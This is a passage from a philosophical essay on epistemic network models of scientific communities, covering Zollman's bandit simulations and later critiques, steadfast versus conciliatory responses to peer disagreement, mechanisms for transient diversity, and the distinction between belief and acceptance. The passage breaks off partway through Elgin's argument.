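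Bala and Goyal imagined infinitely many such people standing in a line, each able to see only the person on either side. Under mild assumptions about people's initial beliefs, this population is certain to end up with the better option. When they added a "royal family" of a few individuals whom everybody can see, this was no longer certain. A run of unlucky results in the royal family can lead the whole population to abandon the better option at the same time.

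Zollman shows how this can happen with only four medical researchers. They give a new treatment probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 of being better than the old one. The two who think it is probably better try it. The new treatment is better, but both get a disappointing result, which has probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Each disappointing result multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by two thirds. If all four researchers see both results, their probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Now none of them thinks the new treatment is probably better, so nobody tries it again and they never get more evidence about it.

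The probability that both results are disappointing is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would have stayed at about 0.56 and run another trial.

To find out whether the effect is general, Zollman simulated groups of three to ten researchers, 10,000 times for each arrangement. The old method succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. In a *cycle*, the researchers form a ring and each sees the results of two neighbors. A *wheel* is a cycle in which one member is also linked to everybody. In a *complete network*, everybody sees everybody's results. The cycle settled on the better method most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. Since the complete network has no royal family and still did worst, the failures seem to come from the number of links rather than their unequal distribution.

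He then tested every possible network of up to six people, and found that the share of possible links that were present predicted success better than any other common measure of a network's shape. Groups with more links were less reliable. When the people testing the new method had poor results, about four times as many researchers changed methods in a complete network of six as in the most reliable network of that size. When only one person was still using the new method, that person was almost three times as likely to abandon it in the next round in the complete network as in the most reliable one.

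The complete network was much faster, though, because the links that spread bad results also spread good ones. Among the six-person networks, the probability of success varied only between about 80% and 90%, while the average time to success ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand. Zollman says that whether the extra reliability is worth the wait depends on the circumstances.

Networks in this model can also make only one kind of lasting mistake, which is to give up on a new method that is better. If the old method is better, every network eventually settles on it, because people who try the new one keep getting evidence against it. Sparse communication therefore protects a community against losing a good new idea and only delays the rejection of a bad one.

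In Zollman's model, researchers never work on a method they think is worse. He defends this assumption on the grounds that career incentives favor present success and that everybody would rather leave the burden of exploration to somebody else. He also considers it an advantage over Kitcher's solution, in which some scientists pursue a prize by working on a method they expect to fail. But the assumption means that researchers can pursue different methods only if their beliefs differ. Because Zollman built this link between belief and pursuit into the model, it can't be cited as evidence for premise 2, that rival approaches survive only if some people stand firm in belief.

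### Stubborn priors

The 2007 model simplifies by assuming that everybody knows the old method's success rate exactly and that the new method's rate can take only two values. Zollman dropped both assumptions in 2010. Each researcher now starts with a *beta distribution* for each method, a curve that spreads belief over all success rates between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, fix its shape, and the researcher expects a success rate of α/(α + β). After *s* successes in *n* trials, α becomes α + *s* and β becomes β + *n* − *s*. The starting values of α and β, which define the researcher's *prior*, therefore work like counts of successes and failures already seen.

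The sum α + β measures how stubborn a researcher is. A researcher with α = β = 4 and one with α = β = 44 both expect a success rate of 0.5. If both then see 8 successes in 12 trials, the first will expect (4 + 8)/(8 + 12), or 0.6, and the second (44 + 8)/(88 + 12), or 0.52. The second researcher behaves like somebody who has already watched 88 trials. Her caution would be reasonable if she had, but Zollman assigns the priors at random, so his stubborn researchers have no evidence behind them.

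He calls such priors extreme, although they needn't involve an extreme opinion. A researcher with α = β = 44 is undecided but slow to update on new data. This also isn't quite steadfastness in the face of disagreement, since the researchers see one another's data but never respond to one another's opinions. Representing agents who conciliate would require a different model.

In the first set of 2010 simulations the priors were weak, with every α and β drawn at random between 0 and 4. The two methods had success rates of 0.5 and 0.499. In each round every researcher applied the method that looked better 1,000 times and shared the number of successes with neighbors. A run lasted 10,000 rounds and counted as a success only if every researcher had settled on the better method by the end. The methods are so similar that if one researcher tried each method for a single round, the worse method would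 come out ahead about 47% of the time.

In this model, even a researcher working alone can get stuck on the worse method. Suppose she expects method 1 to succeed 25% of the time and method 2 to succeed 75% of the time, when the true rates are 80% and 75%. She tries method 2, finds that it performs as she expected, and never discovers that method 1 is better. Colleagues with different priors can help her discover this, as long as they don't all abandon method 1 first. As in 2007, the cycle did better than the wheel, and the wheel did better than the complete network.

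Zollman then allowed stronger priors by raising the upper limit on α and β. With a limit of 1,000, the results for groups of seven were much as before. At around 3,000, all three networks did about equally well, though slightly worse than the best network at either extreme. At 7,000, the order had reversed and the complete network was by far the best.

This reversal had two separate causes. The complete network improved because early bad luck no longer changed anyone's beliefs very much. The cycle got worse because its members received too little information to overcome their initial beliefs. For example, a researcher with α = 6,000 and β = 1,000 expects a success rate of about 0.86. If the true rate is 0.5, she has to see roughly 2.5 million trials before her expectation falls to 0.501. Working alone, she would need about 2,500 rounds. Seven people who all used the method and shared all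 their results would need about 360 rounds, while a member of a cycle, who sees at most three sets of results per round, would need more than 800.

Many groups with both strong priors and few links had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds of experiments. Zollman counts this as failure. Some of those groups might have agreed given more time, but he thinks 10,000 rounds is more than any real community could expect. Either strong priors or few links can stop a community from giving up too early, but having both can stop it from reaching agreement.

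This is why Zollman aims for transient diversity rather than diversity as such. The problem does not come up in Kitcher's and Strevens's models, where everybody knows at once when a method has succeeded. In a bandit model, the community has to work out from noisy results which method is better, and a researcher who holds out after the question is settled wastes effort on the worse one. Wu and O'Connor (2021) likewise warn that the mechanisms that keep scientific practice varied can do harm by delaying consensus on a successful theory. In medicine, the delay harms patients. Zollman remarks that if ulcer researchers had been both badly informed and dogmatic, they might still be debating whether acid or bacteria cause ulcers.

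### How often sparse communication helps

Zollman said in 2007 that the ranking of the three networks stayed the same at every setting he tried. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tests a much wider range. It varies the better method's success rate from 0.501 to 0.7, the number of trials per round from 1 to 6,000, and the size of the group from 4 to 100, with at least 10,000 simulations at each setting. It measures the difference between how often a cycle and a complete network settle on the better method, which it calls the *Zollman effect*.

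The effect shrank quickly as the better method's advantage grew. For ten researchers making 1,000 trials a round, it was below 2 percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and had vanished at 52.5%. This is because misleading results become rarer. At a true success rate of 50.1%, a batch of 1,000 trials suggests that the new method is worse than the old about 46% of the time. At 51% this happens in about 25% of batches, and at 52.5% in only 5%. A complete network then rarely reaches the wrong conclusion, so sparse communication can prevent few errors.

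Larger groups also need less protection, because they collect more data before anybody decides. In groups of 100 with a success rate of 50.1%, researchers in the cycle found the better method every time, and those in the complete network found it 99.12% of the time. Researchers in the cycle took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree, about a hundred times as many as the 20 rounds in the complete network.

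Fewer trials per round, by contrast, made the effect stronger. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sparse communication helps only when learning is hard, which in these models means a small community, small batches of data and two methods of nearly equal merit. They never saw the effect reverse in Zollman's type of model, so where sparse communication doesn't help, it only slows learning.

The size of the advantage also matters because it determines how much a community loses by settling on the worse method. In Zollman's original setting, the loss is one success in every thousand attempts, and avoiding it is a small gain for hundreds of extra rounds. This objection has limits, though, because how informative a batch is depends roughly on the number of trials multiplied by the square of the gap between the success rates. Ten trials with a gap of one percentage point are therefore about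 as informative as 1,000 trials with a gap of a tenth of a point. Fields where each experiment is small and expensive could face Zollman's problem with differences that people would care about.

No one knows whether any real field is in that position. Rosenstock and colleagues think the models are too simplified to tell which settings match which communities, and that this should make us less confident that the effect is common in science. They don't dismiss the effect, and they cite two experiments with human subjects that found something similar.

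They think two of the model's lessons hold up better. Transient diversity was necessary for good results in all the models they discuss, and a network's structure seems to matter only when the problem is hard. If so, the case for premise 1, that communities learn better when their members pursue rival approaches for long enough, is stronger than the case for withholding information from scientists.

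Hiding results is also an odd way to get diversity, because it withholds data when good data are scarce. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer remedies that let everybody use all the data. Researchers could be more stubborn or more willing to explore, or a field could demand more evidence before it accepts or rejects a theory. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compare five factors that can prevent premature agreement: the density of the network, the size of the community, the strength of prior beliefs, adaptive ways of learning, and weak ties between groups. They find that cutting links is only one way to improve accuracy, and that gains in accuracy often require a lot of resources.

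Zollman himself no longer offers a general recommendation. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a survey of the field, Zollman (2025) writes that whether more connections are good or bad for reliable belief depends on the kind of learning problem the community faces and on other features of the community.

### Data, opinions and verdicts

It also depends on what researchers communicate. The researchers in Zollman's model share raw results, but real scientists also tell one another how confident they are, or just which side they are on. Assaad's *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (2025) compared these forms of communication under identical conditions.

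Assaad's simulated groups had ten members who tried to decide whether a hypothesis was true, which it always was. In each of 100 rounds, every member received one piece of evidence, which supported the hypothesis with a probability that he varied from 0.51 to 0.9. He gave the same evidence to four versions of the group. In one version, nobody communicated. In another, members passed their evidence to their neighbors. In the averaging version, each member's belief was halfway between what their own evidence supported and the average belief of their neighbors. In the testimony version, members announced only whether they thought the hypothesis was true or false, and listeners treated each announcement as one more piece of evidence.

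When everybody interpreted the evidence correctly, sharing it gave the most accurate beliefs. Averaging was less accurate but still better than no communication. Testimony did worst, and groups that used it often became certain that the true hypothesis was false. A member with eight neighbors hears eight announcements for every piece of evidence they collect. If the first few pieces are misleading, members announce "false," their neighbors take this as evidence and announce "false" as well, and these announcements outweigh later evidence.

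The ranking changed when Assaad gave each member a fixed bias, a tendency to read every piece of evidence as somewhat more or less favorable to the hypothesis than it was. When the evidence was weak, sharing it now did worse than not communicating, and averaging did best. With evidence that is right only 51% of the time, a member with the strongest negative bias reads even a favorable result as slight evidence against the hypothesis, so more data only leads that member to the wrong conclusion faster. Averaging helps because the biases are equally likely to go either way and partly cancel out, but it could not have removed a bias that everyone shared.

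Assaad concludes that some form of communication usually helps. This does not refute Zollman's result, because Assaad's simulated researchers receive new evidence about the hypothesis in every round, whatever they believe. They never choose which approach to work on, so they cannot abandon a good one. The comparison shows that "more communication" is too vague to recommend or condemn. Shared data can mislead a group that uses early results to decide what to study, while shared verdicts can mislead a group even if evidence keeps arriving.

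Rational people can fall into the second trap too. Zollman's survey describes a game in which players draw three marbles each from a bag and announce in turn whether they think it holds more red or more blue. Suppose you draw two blue and one red, but the first player has announced "red." That player must have drawn at least two red marbles, so the two of you have drawn at least as many red as blue, and quite possibly more. You should say "red" too. Any players between the first and you may have reasoned the same way, and those after you will too. A long row of people can therefore say "red" when most of the marbles they have drawn are blue, which they would have noticed if they had shown one another their marbles.

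*Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) draws a finer distinction, between a scientist telling a colleague what a theory predicts if it is true and telling them how strongly she favors it over its rival. The paper models the dispute over combustion with simulated researchers who consider both the phlogiston and oxygen theories. Eight observe how much gas a burning substance takes up, and eight observe how its mass changes. The simulated substance gets heavier, as it should if it takes in oxygen, whereas it should get lighter if it releases phlogiston.

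When the researchers shared only the theories' predictions, the two groups kept communicating, but the gas group favored phlogiston and the mass group favored oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they favored each theory, both groups came to favor oxygen. So the survival of diversity did not depend only on the amount of communication. Its survival was bad here because the mass group already had the evidence that settled the matter. If the more confident group had been wrong, sharing its confidence would presumably have spread the error just as effectively.

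None of these simulations shows that a loss of variety makes real groups of investigators do worse. *The Weight of Teamwork* (2026) is one of the few studies to have looked for this effect directly, using language models that search for scientific laws. The models proposed a median of 8.5 distinct candidate laws per problem when they worked independently, 7 in a complete network, 5 in a star (where one model is linked to all the others), and 2 in a ring. Zollman's results would suggest the reverse, since his sparse networks preserved variety best. Across 100 problems, the change in variety was clearly related to the change in performance only for the star. The check was exploratory, and the language models were proposing laws instead of choosing between two known methods, so it is weak evidence about bandit models, but it does not support the assumption that variety explains a network's success.

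## Whether diversity depends on steadfast belief

Zollman's model ties what researchers work on to what they believe. Other models separate the two, so they can be used to test premise 2 of the argument for standing firm, the claim that rival approaches survive only if some researchers stand firm in belief.

### The independence thesis

Defenders of stubbornness often assume that what is rational for one scientist can be bad for the community, and vice versa. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) made this assumption precise in *The Independence Thesis*. Their *independence thesis* is that rational individuals can form irrational groups, and that rational groups can consist of irrational individuals. They proved a version of each claim for researchers who face a bandit problem.

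They count a way of choosing experiments as rational if the probability that the researcher picks the best option approaches 1 as the experiments go on. Some methods pass this test when one person uses them but fail when several people use them together.

Suppose a psychologist is choosing among theories of how people mentally represent concepts. She usually tests the theory with the best record so far, but sometimes picks one at random. If she works alone, the probability of a random pick is 1 in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on. The sum of these probabilities grows without limit, so she never stops making random picks and eventually finds the best theory. Now suppose she picks at random less often when she sees more evidence from other people. With two colleagues who share their results, she sees three results for each test she runs, and her rule lowers the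 probability of a random pick to 1/8 in the second round and 1/27 in the third. These probabilities add up to only about 1.2. If her colleagues follow the same rule, the three of them will make fewer than four random picks in total on average, however long they work, and they can all get stuck on an inferior theory.

To prove the other half of the thesis, Mayo-Wilson and colleagues imagined researchers who each favor one theory. In round *n*, each researcher tests her favorite with probability 1/*n* and otherwise tests whichever theory has the best record. A researcher working alone this way may never find the best theory, because she tries only her favorite and the current leader. But if every theory is the favorite of at least one person in a connected network, everybody eventually settles on the best one. Its supporter keeps returning to it, her neighbors see the results and take it up,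 and then their neighbors do the same.

This theorem supports persistence in pursuing a theory, which a researcher can combine with any belief. It does not prove that science needs people with stubborn beliefs, though it can look that way. The researchers with favorites judge every theory's record by all the results they see, and are stubborn only about what they sometimes test. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues say that they are modeling patterns of activity and take no position on the psychology behind them. "Irrational" is a strong word for the researchers with favorites, since it means only that their method could fail if they worked alone, which few scientists do.

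The first half of the thesis depends on a fairly lenient standard for individuals. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also consider a stricter one, on which a method must lead its user to the best option whatever others in the network do. Any group whose members all use such methods succeeds as a group. Such methods always exist, as *Wisdom of Crowds vs. Groupthink* (Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks 2010) points out, because a researcher can use a method that works in isolation and ignore her neighbors. That would be a very wasteful way to run a science, but the theorems concern only what happens in the limit, so they do not take into account how quickly researchers get there.

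### Douven's model of peer disagreement

The researchers in these theorems share results but never respond to one another's opinions. Igor Douven simulated that response in 2010, and Justin, Šešelja and colleagues (2025), in *The Mix Matters*, have since reproduced and criticized his model. Each agent tries to estimate a number between 0 and 1. In every round the agent gets a new reading of the number, which contains some random error, and forms a new opinion by this rule:

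new opinion = *a* × (average of the opinions considered) + (1 − *a*) × (new reading)

Steadfast agents consider only their own previous opinion, and for them *a* is 0.5. Conciliating agents take the average of all opinions within 0.1 of their own, and for them *a* is 0.9.

Douven found that steadfast agents quickly got moderately close to the truth but never much closer, while conciliating agents took longer and ended up much more accurate. He concluded that the right response to disagreement depends on whether speed or accuracy matters more, and doubted that anything general could be said about it.

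The trade-off comes mostly from the choice of *a*. On average, a steadfast agent's opinion moves half of the remaining distance to the truth in each round, while a conciliating group's moves a tenth. After five rounds, the steadfast agent has about 3% of the original distance left and the conciliating group 59%. But the steadfast agent gives half the weight to its latest reading, so errors in the readings keep shifting its opinion. The same trade-off appears without any conciliation. An agent who consulted nobody and set *a* at 0.9 would be as slow as the conciliators, but its long-run errors would be only about 40% as large as a steadfast agent's. When Justin and colleagues set *a* at 0.5 for both kinds of agent, the conciliators were at least as accurate, and standing firm no longer gave any advantage in speed.

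They also object that Douven's agents do not keep track of how much evidence they have seen. A steadfast agent that starts at 0.5 and gets readings of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 ends at 0.7, although the average of the four readings is 0.6. Giving the agents a memory, along with a more realistic pattern of errors, reduced the trade-off but did not remove it.

A more important limitation for premise 2 is that Douven's agents, like Assaad's, never choose what to investigate, so no approach can die out for lack of people to work on it. Justin and colleagues find a similar gap in an argument by Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt, who hold that staying steadfast leads scientists to uncover new evidence and examine existing evidence more closely. Both are actions, and a scientist who has suspended judgment can also take them.

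### Crossing norms of belief with norms of inquiry

Justin and colleagues therefore built a bandit model in which agents choose what to test and tell one another what they believe. In each round, every agent picks one of two options, tests it 1,000 times and shares the results with the group. Everyone updates their beliefs on all the results. The agents then announce how often they expect each option to succeed, and respond to one another's announcements. The true success rates are 50.1% and 50%. Justin and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times, with groups of 3 to 12 agents and 10,000 rounds per run.

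The agents all see the same data, so they disagree only because they start with different beliefs. As in Zollman's 2010 model, these starting beliefs work like counts of successes and failures already seen, here chosen at random between 1 and 250. The options are so similar that even these weak beliefs matter. An agent whose starting belief is worth 250 trials and predicts 60% success will still expect about 50.5% after 5,000 further trials that succeed half the time. That excess over 50% is nearly five times the true difference between the options.

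The study compares three norms for responding to the announcements:

- **Steadfast:** the agent ignores what others believe, though not the data they share.
- **Belief conciliation:** the agent adopts the group's average expectation for each option.
- **Resilience conciliation:** the agent keeps the same expectation but holds it less firmly, so that new data will move it further.

The last of these follows a suggestion by Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen. When a large group disagrees, a scientist may learn that she has probably made a mistake without learning which way to correct it. For example, an agent with counts of 1,000 successes and 1,000 failures expects a success rate of 50%. If one colleague expects 51%, the agent's counts fall to 950 each.

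Each norm of belief is paired with each of three norms of inquiry. Under the *credence-based* norm, an agent always tests the option that looks better, as in Zollman's model. Under the *epsilon-greedy* norm, the agent does this 99.5% of the time and otherwise tests the other option. Under *rational inertia*, the agent switches only after the other option has looked better for a set number of rounds (10 in the main simulations).

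When agents always tested whichever option looked better to them, both kinds of conciliating group settled on the better option significantly less often than steadfast groups did. Agents who average their beliefs always agree at the end of a round, so they all test the same option next, and misleading early results can lead the whole group to settle on the worse one. Agents who merely held their beliefs less firmly had the same problem, because they all soon formed similar opinions from the data.

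With a little exploration, the harm disappeared, and conciliating and steadfast groups did equally well under the epsilon-greedy norm. Even at an exploration rate of 0.5%, ten agents who all preferred the worse option would together test the better one about 500 times over 10,000 rounds, with 1,000 trials each time. Justin and colleagues chose such a low rate so that exploration would not make the problem trivial, and for most group sizes some runs still failed.

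Inertia helped both conciliating and steadfast groups, though steadfast groups kept an advantage when agents waited only 10 rounds before switching. When agents waited 50 rounds, conciliating groups of ten settled on the better option in 93.1% of runs, compared with 95.7% for steadfast groups of the same size. This gap is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real, but it is small and shrank further with longer waits. A conciliating agent may spend those 50 rounds testing an option that everyone in the group, including the agent, thinks is worse.

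So premise 2 holds for agents who always work on what they think is best, but not for those who explore. Justin and colleagues also did not reproduce Douven's trade-off. Under the credence-based norm, groups that averaged their beliefs agreed sooner but were less accurate, the opposite of his result.

The size of these effects may not generalize, because the study used only one pair of success rates and only complete networks. Rosenstock and colleagues found that the advantage of sparse communication vanished once the better option was clearly better, and the harm from conciliation may well fade in the same way. The steadfast agents are also mild dissenters, since they accept all of their rivals' data and ignore only their rivals' opinions about it. The study therefore does not support scientists who dismiss the other side's experiments.

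The model leaves out practical limits on the exploration that makes conciliation harmless. Justin and colleagues note that a new line of experiments may be affordable in cognitive psychology but prohibitively expensive in parts of physics, and that doctors may not be free to give patients a drug they believe to be much worse. Fields with such limits may be unable to adopt the norm of inquiry that would let their members conciliate safely.

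### Other sources of diversity

Exploration and inertia are two of many mechanisms. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) surveys the rest of the network models, and some of the mechanisms it describes do maintain diversity by making beliefs hard to change.

The clearest case is confirmation bias. Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor simulated researchers who are more likely to engage with evidence that fits what they already believe. Groups with a mild bias did better than groups without one, because their members stuck with each theory for longer. With a stronger bias, the groups split into camps that engaged only with evidence that fit their beliefs and never agreed. This mechanism needs beliefs that resist data, which steadfastness does not require. The model is also a bandit model in which agents test what they believe is best, so the result shows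 that stubborn belief can supply variety but leaves open whether anything else could supply it with fewer drawbacks.

Distrust between groups can have a similar effect. In a model by Sina Fazelpour and Daniel Steel, two subgroups that moderately distrusted each other learned better than a fully trusting community, again because agreement took longer. Members only had to discount the other group's results, without being stubborn about a theory. Too much distrust, however, stopped the community from agreeing in the time available.

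Researchers also lose variety when they copy what their colleagues do. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023), by James Weatherall and Cailin O'Connor, examines researchers who prefer to act as their neighbors act. On the whole, this preference made science less successful, and in some networks it produced lasting polarization in both belief and action. Researchers could avoid this by acting on their own judgment, even if they change that judgment when a peer disagrees. A doctor who comes to favor a new treatment after listening to a colleague, and then uses it although most of the hospital does not, has conciliated without conforming. But acting on one's own judgment protects variety only while judgments differ. If all the doctors have conciliated to the same opinion, they will all use the same treatment.

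*Strategic disagreement* avoids that problem. A researcher can take up a theory because too few people are working on it, just as some of Kitcher's chemists choose the less crowded method. To do this she needs to know what her colleagues are working on, and their opinions matter much less. Justin and colleagues point out that in Carlos Santana's bandit model of disagreement, agents learn which option others are testing but not what they believe. A strategic dissenter need not be stubborn, since she has a reason to leave the theory once enough others take it up. However, if she publicly argues for the theory as though she believed it, she may mislead people who take her confidence as evidence. She avoids this if she works on the theory but tells anyone who asks what she thinks its chances are.

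Scientists may also pursue different approaches because they want different things from them. Michelini and Osorio (2025), in *Can Scientific Communities Benefit from a Diversity of Standards?*, give the example of photosynthesis research. Justus von Liebig proposed a model in 1843 to improve crop production, and Adolf Baeyer proposed another in 1870 to explain the role of formaldehyde. Scientists considered both models valuable until the 1920s and adapted parts of earlier models to their own purposes.

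Michelini and Osorio simulated 30 researchers. Each researcher's approach consists of ten design choices, each with two options. The value of each choice depends on five of the others, so improving one can make others less valuable. In each step, a researcher changes one choice and keeps the change if it raises the approach's score by her own standards. She can then adopt an approach that a colleague has shared. When everyone had the same standards and communicated freely, the group often converged quickly on a mediocre approach.

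Groups with different standards explored far more, but whether this helped depended on what researchers shared and with whom. If they told only a few neighbors about the approach they had adopted, discoveries rarely reached those who could use them. If everyone told everyone about every approach they had tried, including those they had rejected, researchers could find what they were looking for among the approaches others had rejected. With this full sharing, a group whose standards diverged on about 30% of the points to be judged could overtake a group with shared standards, even when the latter used the sparse communication that suited it best. However, the groups with shared standards were well ahead for the first 30 to 40 steps.

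None of this requires stubborn belief. The researchers adopt a colleague's approach whenever it serves their purposes better, and two people who want different things from a model need not disagree about any fact, so they may have nothing to conciliate about. But the benefit appears only when each researcher's success is measured by her own standards. When Michelini and Osorio treated one set of standards as correct, groups with diverse standards never did better than uniform ones. Their result therefore applies to photosynthesis models built for different purposes, but not to a question like the infection fatality rate of COVID-19, which has one right answer for everyone. The variety is also often permanent, since researchers with different aims may rightly settle on different approaches.

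A single researcher can also keep several theories in mind, as the agents do in Hallgren and colleagues' simulations of the dispute over combustion. In one experiment, 16 such agents saw 80 rounds of evidence that fitted phlogiston, followed by evidence that fitted oxygen. After a period of uncertainty, they switched theories. No agent had to champion oxygen during the first 80 rounds for the theory to be available later. Agents with only one set of estimates adjusted it when the evidence changed, but had no rival theory to switch to.

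As in the experiment with the gas and mass groups, sharing support for the theories spread the right answer, this time from four well-informed agents to twenty who saw little of the new evidence. Each agent conciliated by moving its support slightly toward the group's average. But both theories stay available throughout these simulations, and the agents never choose an experiment. Hallgren and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the benefit of keeping a theory that is out of favor. Researchers evidently don't need to be stubborn to remember a rival theory, but getting one of them to spend a year testing it may take something more.

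### Which mechanisms a community could use

Wu and O'Connor ask which of these mechanisms would be practical and ethical in a real community. They do not rank the mechanisms numerically, but they clearly prefer some of the others to stubbornness.

In an ideally coordinated community, most members would work on the most promising option. Either each member would occasionally test the other options, or a few laboratories would test them all the time. Like Kitcher's ten researchers, such a community would not need variety of opinion, because its members would agree on who tests what.

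Real scientists choose their own topics, and each has an incentive to leave the unpromising ones to somebody else. Erich Kummerfeld and Kevin Zollman, who studied this problem in a bandit model, suggested that funding agencies could correct it. Wu and O'Connor agree, and propose that funders give most of their money to the leading approaches and smaller amounts to less promising ones, with more exploration where accuracy matters more than speed. In fields where laboratories cannot easily change direction, a funder can give long-term grants to a few that already work on an unpopular approach. Since people who take these grants are less likely to make a discovery and get the credit for it, Wu and O'Connor think fairness may require compensating them.

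A funder also has to know which approaches are promising, and experts often disagree deeply about that. Wu and O'Connor suggest lotteries for such cases. The funder rejects clearly inadequate proposals, perhaps accepts a few exceptional ones, and draws lots for the rest, possibly giving better odds to approaches that reviewers prefer. A lottery can support varied work without anyone calculating the best division of labor. Coordination is harder when money comes from many sources. In the United States, businesses fund 72% of research and development, and they have their own reasons for choosing projects.

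Wu and O'Connor also favor making the research community more demographically diverse and promoting the work of researchers whom others tend to ignore. Jingyi Wu had found that when a dominant group ignores a marginalized group's results, the marginalized group reaches the truth more often, because it learns from everyone's experiments. This effect does not justify preserving the injustice, but a community can benefit from it by listening to the marginalized group, which has learned more. Based on a similar model, Wu and O'Connor recommend that companies share their research, perhaps after a period of secrecy that preserves the incentive to do research.

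They reject Zollman's idea of restricting communication as a general policy, partly because it would be hard to carry out, but they make an exception for temporary isolation. The four teams that produced images of a black hole for the Event Horizon Telescope worked separately, with different methods, before comparing results. Their agreement was more convincing because they could not have copied one another's mistakes. Temporary isolation needs a schedule and a rule about who talks to whom, and it works whatever the teams believe.

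Wu and O'Connor are more ambivalent about confirmation bias and stubbornness. Neither trait wrongs other people the way ignoring a marginalized colleague does, and trying to eliminate them might deprive a community of some useful variety. But they consider it risky to encourage either, because small amounts help in the models while large amounts cause polarization, and nobody knows how to adjust deep-seated psychological traits to the right level. They also cite Santana's argument that stubborn scientists who oppose a consensus can damage public trust in science. A funder who has supported too much exploration can cut the budget the next year, but there is no comparable way to make a scientist less stubborn once a question has been settled.

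In medicine, beliefs matter for another reason. Under the principle of *equipoise*, doctors may enroll patients in a trial only if they are uncertain which treatment is better. A funder cannot ethically pay doctors to give patients a drug that all the doctors think is inferior. If the doctors disagree, the funder can pay each side to test the treatment it prefers, so steadfast disagreement would keep both treatments in use. Conciliation could sometimes do this too, because doctors who start with opposite opinions and meet in the middle become uncertain, and so may run a trial. But if they conciliate to 90% confidence in one drug, there may be no one left who can ethically test the other.

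How much exploration is worthwhile also depends on the problem. Wu and O'Connor give the example of a drug that does worse than its rival on its own but is very effective in combination with another therapy. A community that dropped the drug after a fair comparison would never find this out. But sometimes a single experiment is enough to decide between two theories, and then it hardly matters how many people are working on each.

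Funding can get people to work on an approach they doubt, but Justin and colleagues, like Kitcher, assume that doubters work as well as believers. If doubters set up experiments carelessly or explain away encouraging results, a community could divide its money perfectly and still fail to give an unpopular approach a fair test.

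## Belief and acceptance

A researcher who works on an approach she doubts still has to reason as though it were right, at least when she predicts what an experiment will show or interprets an odd result. Kitcher doubted that rationality could have one rule for belief and another for pursuit. Other philosophers have described attitudes that would allow both, and the best known is acceptance.

To believe a claim is, roughly, to feel that it is true, while to *accept* it is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise. A false belief is defective however useful it is, but a policy of using a false premise can serve its purpose, for instance by leading quickly to the experiment that refutes the premise. People can decide to accept a claim, much as they can decide to exercise three times a week, but they can't normally decide to feel that it is true.

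Researchers can also limit acceptance to a context. Dellsén's *Reconstructed Empiricism* gives the example of a defense attorney who treats her client as innocent in her legal work while feeling strongly that he is guilty. She needn't assume he is innocent when deciding whether to lend him money. Bratman's *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992) argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one setting and not in another. Giesecke, for example, could have used a fatality rate of 0.1% to design an antibody study without using it to advise a government.

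### Van Fraassen and Cohen

Bas van Fraassen developed his version of acceptance in *The Scientific Image* (1980) to oppose scientific realists, who hold that accepting a theory involves believing it is true. On his view, acceptance involves believing only that the theory is *empirically adequate*, meaning that its claims about observable things and events are true. A thing is observable if people in the right place could perceive it without instruments, so dinosaurs are observable and electrons are not. Van Fraassen thinks someone could grant that a particle theory of light fits the phenomena and remain agnostic about whether light exists.

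Acceptance in this sense also includes a commitment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, the scientist takes up the theory's research program and bets that it can account for all the relevant phenomena. The philosopher Richard Healey objects that scientists accept theories they know conflict with some observations. A defender of van Fraassen can answer that acceptance comes in degrees, and that these scientists accept such theories to a high degree but with reservations.

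L. Jonathan Cohen's version of acceptance, from *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), requires no belief in the theory at all. Cohen defines belief as a disposition to feel that a claim is true when one considers it, whether or not one is willing to act on it. He defines acceptance as a policy of reasoning and acting from a claim in some setting, even if it doesn't feel true.

Dellsén illustrates the difference with Alyssa, a deeply religious evolutionary biologist. She relies on the theory of natural selection in her explanations and predictions, but her faith makes her psychologically unable to believe any part of it, including its claims about observable things. She accepts the theory by Cohen's definition but not by van Fraassen's, which requires her to believe that it is empirically adequate. A colleague who believed it was empirically adequate but stayed agnostic about genes could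 accept the theory in both senses.

Van Fraassen's acceptance lets two physicists use a theory of electrons without taking sides on whether electrons exist. Ferguson and Giesecke disagreed about how many people would die, so this kind of acceptance would have helped them little. Neither could have accepted his own estimate in van Fraassen's sense without believing what it implied about deaths, and conciliation would have weakened that belief. Each could still have accepted his estimate in Cohen's sense, which does not require belief.

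Some philosophers, including Simon Blackburn and Paul Horwich, argue that acceptance and belief are the same thing. If believing a claim and accepting it are just the same disposition to behave in certain ways, then Alyssa, who accepts natural selection, also believes in it. Dellsén replies that she behaves differently from a believer outside work, where she will not assert that the theory's predictions are correct. This reply works for Alyssa because evolution comes up outside the laboratory, but it works less well for a physicist whose views on magnetic monopoles affect nothing else in his life.

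Whether scientists often accept theories without believing them is an empirical question. The encyclopedia cites a survey by Beebe and Dellsén (2020), which found that the attitudes of practicing scientists largely fit van Fraassen's account. This is some evidence against the idea that only scientists who believe a theory will use it.

### Elgin's argument

Elgin (2010), in *Persistent disagreement*, uses Cohen's distinction to change the question about disagreement between peers. Her argument goes roughly like this:

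1. If someone ought to hold a belief, or to suspend it, then she must be able to do so.
2. People cannot choose what to believe.
3. So nobody has a duty to hold firm in belief, or to conciliate, when a peer disagrees.
4. People can choose what to accept.
5. So the useful question is how a peer's disagreement should affect what one accepts.

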